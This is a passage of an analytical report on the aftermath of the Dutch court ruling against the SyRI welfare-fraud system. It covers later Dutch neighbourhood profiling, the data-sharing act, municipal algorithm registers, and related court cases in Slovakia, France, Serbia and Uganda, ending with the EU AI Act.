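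The partners prepared a data protection impact assessment for each project, which SyRI had lacked. The finance ministry's data protection officer also wanted one for the cooperation as a whole, so the tax administration and the benefits office stayed out of new projects from July 2021. The judges had objected to SyRI's separate reviews on much the same grounds. But they had rejected the coalition's claim against section 64, so the ruling did not make these projects unlawful.

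Residents probably cared less about how an agency had found their address than about the visit that followed. A mother of three in Zaandam, where a project targeted a single apartment building, told the journalists that inspectors had gone through the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair. She said they had told her to cooperate or risk losing her benefits. The ministry answered that home visits were a last resort and took place only with the resident's consent. When the member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt questioned her, minister Van Gennip acknowledged that refusing a visit could lead an agency to reduce or withdraw a benefit. She defended this by saying that a visit is sometimes the only way to check how someone lives.

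### The reviews and the end of the neighbourhood approach

Carola Schouten, the minister for poverty policy, responded to the investigation by announcing an external review. The first report, *Onderweg naar een toekomstbestendige LSI* (Berkhout, ten Hoor and colleagues, 2023), was an evaluation of the LSI agreement that the partners already had to carry out every five years. According to the ministers, it looked mainly at how the partners worked together. Van Gennip had told Omtzigt that it would contain no overview of what the projects cost and yielded.

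The report is dated March 2023, but the ministers sent it to parliament only on 20 November. In the accompanying letter, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid announced that the partners would start no new neighbourhood projects until they had finished a joint impact assessment, but that projects already under way would continue. Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024) incorrectly describes this as a halt to all such projects.

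That follow-up, based on requests to 21 municipalities and a year of work with local media, found that profiling went well beyond the LSI:

- In Kerkrade, officials chose districts with many welfare recipients and used indicators such as being a single mother on welfare whose child's father is unknown.
- In Venlo, the city went ahead with a project on migrant workers despite criticism from its data protection officer. An internal document called ignoring privacy laws a "political decision".
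- In Gelderland, investigators looked into the family of a woman with multiple sclerosis. One of them wrote in an email about "last names that make me wonder".
- In Breda, the poorest neighbourhood had been the subject of at least six profiling projects.

Journalists selected these examples from the worst they found, so they don't show how common such conduct was. But the internal documents are hard to explain away, particularly where officials continued after a written warning.

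A second external study examined privacy and non-discrimination in actual LSI cases, and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sent it to parliament in late 2024. On 19 May 2025, the ministry announced the end of the neighbourhood approach. The partners had drafted the joint impact assessment, but too few of them wanted to continue, and they had reconsidered whether to fight abuse at the neighbourhood level at all. The LSI also became the LSN, because the old name had "wrong associations".

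The LSN still bases its work on Section 64. It now plans projects by theme, and gave migrant workers as an example of a theme it was exploring. It was also considering permanent regional teams. The minister promised that no project involving data sharing would start until all safeguards were in place, including guidelines for checking whether the choice of a theme itself leads to direct or indirect discrimination. Those guidelines matter because a theme can single out a group as effectively as a postcode can.

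### Two systems often confused with SyRI

The childcare benefits scandal involved a different system, the benefits office's risk classification model, which used machine learning and illegally treated dual nationality as a risk characteristic. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The benefits office also used the model's risk score to select addresses for LSI neighbourhood projects, but the model was not part of SyRI, and the court did not rule on it.

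Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Rotterdam's municipal fraud score, a machine learning model with 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated around 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. Rotterdam had already been running this system, which was more complex than SyRI, for two years when its mayor stopped a SyRI project in 2019 because it "went too far".

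Rotterdam eventually handed over the code and the model, which allowed the journalists to test the system in a way that had been impossible with SyRI. They found discrimination by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts told them that the model did little better than random selection. Bouchallikh and Bromet (2021) had asked the government in *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* how the model could be reconciled with the SyRI ruling. The ruling did not legally apply to the model because Rotterdam was not relying on section 65.

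### The Data Processing by Partnerships Act

The coalition soon turned to a broader law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS), which critics call "Super SyRI". It gives a statutory basis to four partnerships that pool and analyse personal data. They deal with the integrity of the financial sector, criminal and unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people with complex care and safety problems. The LSI is not one of the four. Supporters argue that each agency sees only part of a serious problem, and that clear statutory rules are better than the covenants on which such partnerships used to rely.

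On 25 May 2020 the coalition wrote to the cabinet about the bill. It argued in Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020) that the government, by not appealing, had accepted the court's view that SyRI lacked sufficient limits and effective safeguards against abuse and arbitrariness. Van Ark's letter doesn't quite support this, since she had cited SyRI's poor results and left part of the privacy question open.

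The Council of State and the data protection authority also had concerns about the bill. The justice minister took a year to answer questions submitted in February 2022, and referred in the answers to a draft decree meant to address them (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The act took effect in 2025.

On paper, the act improves on SyRI. It sets up a committee to advise on lawfulness, which partly answers the objection that nobody reviewed the combined processing, although the committee's approval is not required. It also requires regular privacy audits and some public explanation of how the automated analysis works. Whether this fixes the secrecy depends on how specific the explanations are, because a general description of a model would not help anyone contest a particular flag. The act is arguably worse than SyRI on purpose limitation, because organised crime and unexplained wealth are much vaguer targets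 than benefit fraud.

### What public bodies use and disclose now

The Netherlands has had a national algorithm register since December 2022. On 4 September 2025 it listed 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them municipal. Registration is voluntary, so the count depends as much on willingness to register as on use. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, compared the register with what the ten largest municipalities produced when asked for impact assessments of their risk profiling and fraud detection algorithms.

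| Municipality | Algorithms in register, including retired and planned | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | Released documents, three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | Released documents, three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | No documents after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | Published some after seven months, without replying |
| Groningen | 15 | Released documents within weeks |
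| Tilburg | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | No documents after more than six months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | Released documents on time |

Rotterdam's court of audit had counted at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms, but the register listed 18. Breda had registered none, although it had admitted to journalists that it knowingly continued a profiling project that had no legal basis.

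Bagchi could assess only 11 applications, from four cities. Seven looked for violations and four were meant to help people, for instance by spotting debts early. Most were simple filters, and none made decisions on its own. Groningen's, for example, looks for welfare recipients whose assets exceed the legal limit. It flagged 24 percent of the cases in which the city then changed, paused or stopped a benefit, and the rest came from other sources. Groningen reviews these results every year, but Bagchi found that most municipalities hardly ever test whether an algorithm achieves its purpose.

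The legal grounds for profiling were often weak. For Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, Amsterdam relied on a general duty to check entitlement. The city dropped the model because the risk of discrimination was too high. According to the documents, applicants filled in 95 percent of applications unclearly or incompletely, and Bagchi wondered whether a better form would have removed the need for profiling. In another Amsterdam project, meant to find people in poverty, officials noted that they were still looking for a legal basis and were in effect acting ahead of the legislature.

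National policy has become milder in tone. The enforcement plan for 2026 to 2029, which the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid sent to parliament in April 2026, starts from trust and aims to balance preventing mistakes with punishing abuse. National agencies have also used risk models. In 2021 the ministry, UWV and SVB reviewed theirs and found no direct reference to nationality or ethnicity. This finding does not rule out indirect references, such as low literacy, which Bouchallikh and Bromet had raised as a possible stand-in for ethnic background in Rotterdam's model.

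## What did the UN rapporteur do, and what influence has the ruling had abroad?

Philip Alston, an Australian law professor at New York University, was the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights from 2014 to 2020. Special rapporteurs are unpaid experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate and report on a subject. They have no power over governments or courts, but a court can choose to hear from them. Alston tried to shift the focus of the SyRI case from privacy to poverty, which he achieved more in press coverage than in the judgment.

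### The brief and the report

The lawsuit started as a fairly ordinary privacy action, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from the Netherlands on digital welfare states and human rights*. Its author directed a New York University project that helped Alston write his amicus brief. In this account, the focus shifted when the union FNV joined and campaigned against SyRI in two poor districts of Rotterdam, and shifted further when the brief came out in autumn 2019. Press coverage rose both times. The director is not a neutral judge of the brief's importance, but the order of events is plausible.

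Alston became involved because the authorities had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, as the director explained in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), a report on the court hearing. The brief had three main arguments:

- SyRI appeared to discriminate against people with little money and people from minorities, as DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019) summarises it.
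- It threatened the right to social security as well as privacy. Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent can't avoid the checks by giving up the benefit.
- Comparable Dutch systems for finding tax fraud among people with middle and higher incomes had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared.

The third argument is probably the most memorable, but it is more political than legal. Whether richer people would have put up with SyRI has little bearing on whether the State could justify it under Article 8. The comparison matters more to a discrimination claim, which the coalition had not made under the Convention.

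In October 2019, Alston also presented a report to the UN General Assembly on the "digital welfare state", his term for welfare systems in which governments use data and software to assess, monitor and punish claimants. He concluded that governments often justified rapid digitalisation by citing the need to detect welfare fraud. Leijten notes that the accompanying press release was titled "The Netherlands is building a surveillance state for the poor".

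This was strong language for a system with five projects, two of them completed. But the ministry itself had seen surveillance as an advantage. In a 2012 report quoted in the OpenGlobalRights comment, the ministry said a precursor of SyRI had a preventive effect "if it is known that the government is monitoring behind the scenes".

### What the judges took from it

When the Hague judges discussed discrimination, they referred to the brief and shared Alston's concern that a system used only in "problem" districts could stigmatise and exclude the people who live there. The OpenGlobalRights comment presents this as the court's conclusion, but the judges found only a risk of discrimination.

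The judges did not adopt the rest of Alston's brief. The judgment contains no ruling on the right to social security and does not rely on the comparison with tax fraud. The judges also did not share Alston's scepticism about the purpose of such systems, since they accepted that fighting welfare fraud met a pressing social need. The State would probably have lost even without the brief, because the secrecy of the model and the weak safeguards were enough for the court to rule against it.

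### The prediction

On the day of the ruling, Alston said that it "sets a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow". He also predicted that it would be a wake-up call for politicians outside the Netherlands. The UN statement, which the New Zealand site Scoop republished as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), describes the ruling as one of the first by any court to stop a welfare authority from using digital technology in this way.

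The ruling comes from a court of first instance, and judges abroad may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Judges in other countries that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights can draw on it most easily, because they apply the same Article 8. Even they would have to take into account that the Dutch judges tied their reasoning closely to one statute and one secret model.

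The UN statement also says that the court "ordered the immediate halt" of SyRI, but the order contained no ban. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020), an entry in an international database of social rights cases, contains the same mistake. A lawyer abroad who relied on these summaries would think the coalition obtained a stronger remedy than it did.

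### Slovakia: a court that named SyRI

The best evidence of influence on a foreign court comes from Slovakia, and it is weaker than it first looks.

A Slovak law requires businesses to send every receipt to the tax authority in real time through a system called eKasa. The authority combined the receipts with other data to produce a list of risky businesses, which inspectors used to decide whom to check. A restaurant might move up the list, for instance, if its takings looked unusual compared with those of similar restaurants. Husovec points out in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* that the law did not mention any such list. In September 2019, 33 members of parliament challenged the law.

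In its eKasa judgment of 10 November 2021 (*Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky*, 2021), the Slovak Constitutional Court struck down only the rule that sent a customer's identifier to the authority. It upheld the collection of receipts, but ruled that the authority could not use them for automated risk scoring unless parliament passed a law that allowed it and set safeguards.

The Slovak judges mention SyRI in a single paragraph, as one of two examples of what can go wrong when governments assess people automatically without enough oversight. The other is the algorithm that adjusted British school-leavers' grades in 2020. For SyRI, the judges cite a Human Rights Watch page of 8 November 2019, three months before the Dutch ruling. They therefore cited the controversy and not the Dutch judgment, which was by then 21 months old.

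The Dutch and Slovak courts both relied on the remark in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* about states that pioneer new technology. The Slovak judges cite the European judgment directly, so this resemblance does not show Dutch influence.

Their reasoning also differs from the Dutch court's on the main point. In The Hague, the judges left open whether the law was clear enough, and the State lost largely because they could not examine the model. The Slovak judges did not know how their tax authority's system worked either, but said that they didn't need to, because it had no proper basis in law. They added that scoring someone interferes with their rights even if nothing happens to them afterwards, and that it makes no difference whether an official takes the final decision to inspect. They required three kinds of safeguard:

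- transparency, so that people know that the authorities are assessing them automatically;
- an effective way for individuals to correct or contest errors;
- independent supervision of the whole system before and after its introduction, because individuals can't be expected to fix systematic faults through their own cases.

This is arguably a more useful precedent than SyRI for challenging risk scoring, because it sets out for the legislature what a lawful system would need.

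The eKasa judgment is final, but the Slovak parliament has been slow to respond. In *Automation of processes*, Jancat describes parliament as passive about automated decision-making. Meanwhile, the tax authority's tools include a machine learning system that assesses the risk of VAT fraud.

Academics have linked eKasa to the Netherlands more directly than the judges did. A University of Antwerp study of tax algorithms compares eKasa with SyRI, describing both as lacking legality, transparency and insight for the people concerned. The comparison is weaker on legality, because the Dutch court did not decide that question.

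### France: the closest parallel

The French case resembles SyRI most closely. CNAF, the family benefits agency, gives each household registered with it a monthly risk score and uses the scores to choose whom to check. On 15 October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net leads the case and sets out the claim in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024).

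The system is much larger than SyRI, as CNAF's benefits reach 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children. It also has a slightly different aim, which is to find overpayments whether or not anyone cheated. To build the version introduced in 2020, statisticians used an annual survey in which inspectors check 10,500 randomly chosen files. They compared the files that had an overpayment of at least €600 over six months with the rest, tested 4,360 variables and kept 41. Because the files are chosen at random, this method avoids the self-confirming searches that the SyRI coalition complained about.

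The result is a logistic regression, a formula that turns the variables into a score between 0 and 1. Each variable multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed amount. In the 2014 version, which La Quadrature du Net obtained in part, a separation, divorce or bereavement within the last 18 months multiplies the odds by 1.85. A parent who would otherwise score 0.45 has odds of 0.45 to 0.55, or about 0.82. A recent divorce raises those odds to about 1.51, which corresponds to a score of 0.60. Lighthouse Reports estimated that checks begin at about that score, so in this example the divorce alone would be enough to prompt a check.

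The claimants argue that the system has no proper legal basis, breaches Article 8, and discriminates against poor people, disabled workers and single mothers. They also argue that the score is an automated decision under the GDPR. Their evidence on efficiency is more specific than anything the SyRI coalition had. In 2021, checks prompted by the scores made up 69 percent of home checks but identified only 49 percent of the money found. They identified an average of about €1,630 each, compared with €3,680 for home checks that started in other ways.

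These averages support the argument that CNAF has less intrusive ways to recover money, but they don't prove that the model is useless. In 2019, 60.2 percent of the home checks the model prompted found an overpayment, compared with 55 percent of all home checks, and inspectors may reserve their other visits for suspected large frauds.

The application does not cite SyRI in its arguments on proportionality, automated decisions, discrimination or legal basis. Under Article 8, it cites a European judgment from 2003 in a case against the Netherlands. On automated decisions, it relies on SCHUFA, a ruling by the EU's highest court that carries far more weight in France than a ruling from The Hague.

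The claimants also had less need of the SyRI ruling because they knew more about the model. The Dutch judges could find only a risk of discrimination, whereas the French judges can examine the model's variables and weights. On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the source code of the model it had just introduced. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects, and in an opinion to the court the French ombudsperson had confirmed serious discrimination. Later that month, the group also asked for the previous model's code, telling the court that CNAF was using that version when it refused to stop the scoring (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

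Ten more organisations have joined the case, bringing the total to 25. They want the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would bind courts across the EU. The claimants expected a hearing in the spring of 2026, but it is unclear whether the judges have ruled. If the judges ban a model whose code is public, they will go further than the Dutch court, which did not have to decide whether a transparent system could be lawful.

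The November 2025 notes of a CNAF ethics group record a high risk of litigation in Europe over targeting models and a warning that judges could treat a score as an automated decision even if a person is involved. CNAF officials may have had SyRI in mind, among other cases, but the warning about automated decisions points more clearly to SCHUFA.

### Serbia and Uganda: the same people, different cases

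The visible link between SyRI and the cases in Serbia and Uganda is the people involved. *Advancing Accountability*, from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which houses the project that worked on the SyRI brief, lists that brief in The Hague alongside submissions to Serbia's Constitutional Court and Uganda's High Court.

The Serbian case concerns the "social card", a register that combines data on people who claim social assistance from different state databases and alerts social workers to possible discrepancies. Its method is fairly similar to SyRI's. Amnesty International, which took part in the challenge, describes the process as semi-automated decision-making. It is unclear whether the Constitutional Court has decided the case, and there is no evidence that its judges have used the Dutch ruling.

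The Ugandan case has less in common with SyRI, because the harm comes from exclusion rather than a hidden fraud score. The claimants object that the government makes access to health care and to cash grants for older people depend on a national digital ID, which many people lack. Alston asked to intervene as he had in The Hague, and Judge Boniface Wamala admitted him over the objections of the attorney general and the ID authority, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. This shows that Alston used the same method of intervening abroad, but not that the SyRI ruling had any influence there. The outcome in Uganda is also unclear.

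Campaigners have made much larger claims. Privacy International's *The SyRI case* describes the ruling's consequences as "difficult to overstate". The group wrote this soon after the judgment, before any foreign court had time to use it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses some of the same issues. It classifies as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Developers of such systems have to manage risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Public bodies have to register their use of a system, assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

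Several of these duties would have addressed objections that the Hague judges raised. But a public body may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, so the Act would not necessarily have required a new one for each neighbourhood where SyRI was used.

The EU has postponed the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities already using a high-risk system by then generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change its design. A separate ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025 and could cover a welfare agency that used AI to penalise people based on data unrelated to their benefits.

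The Act might not have covered SyRI at all. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. SyRI was probably not AI under this definition if officials chose its indicators, points and cut-off by hand, as the State's description suggests, but it probably was if software learned the points from the results of earlier investigations. The French model is closer to the definition because its weights come from data, although European Commission guidelines place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition.

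It is also debatable whether choosing people for an investigation counts as assessing their eligibility. A SyRI risk report did not reduce anyone's benefit, but the investigation that followed could. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, but an agency could not use this exemption for a system that profiles individuals.

The EU's AI Act mentions neither SyRI nor the Dutch judgment, so its text provides no evidence that the ruling shaped it. Some of its drafters must have known about the case. But the childcare benefits scandal gave them a more dramatic reason to worry about welfare algorithms. The Dutch government resigned over that scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission published its proposal for the Act.
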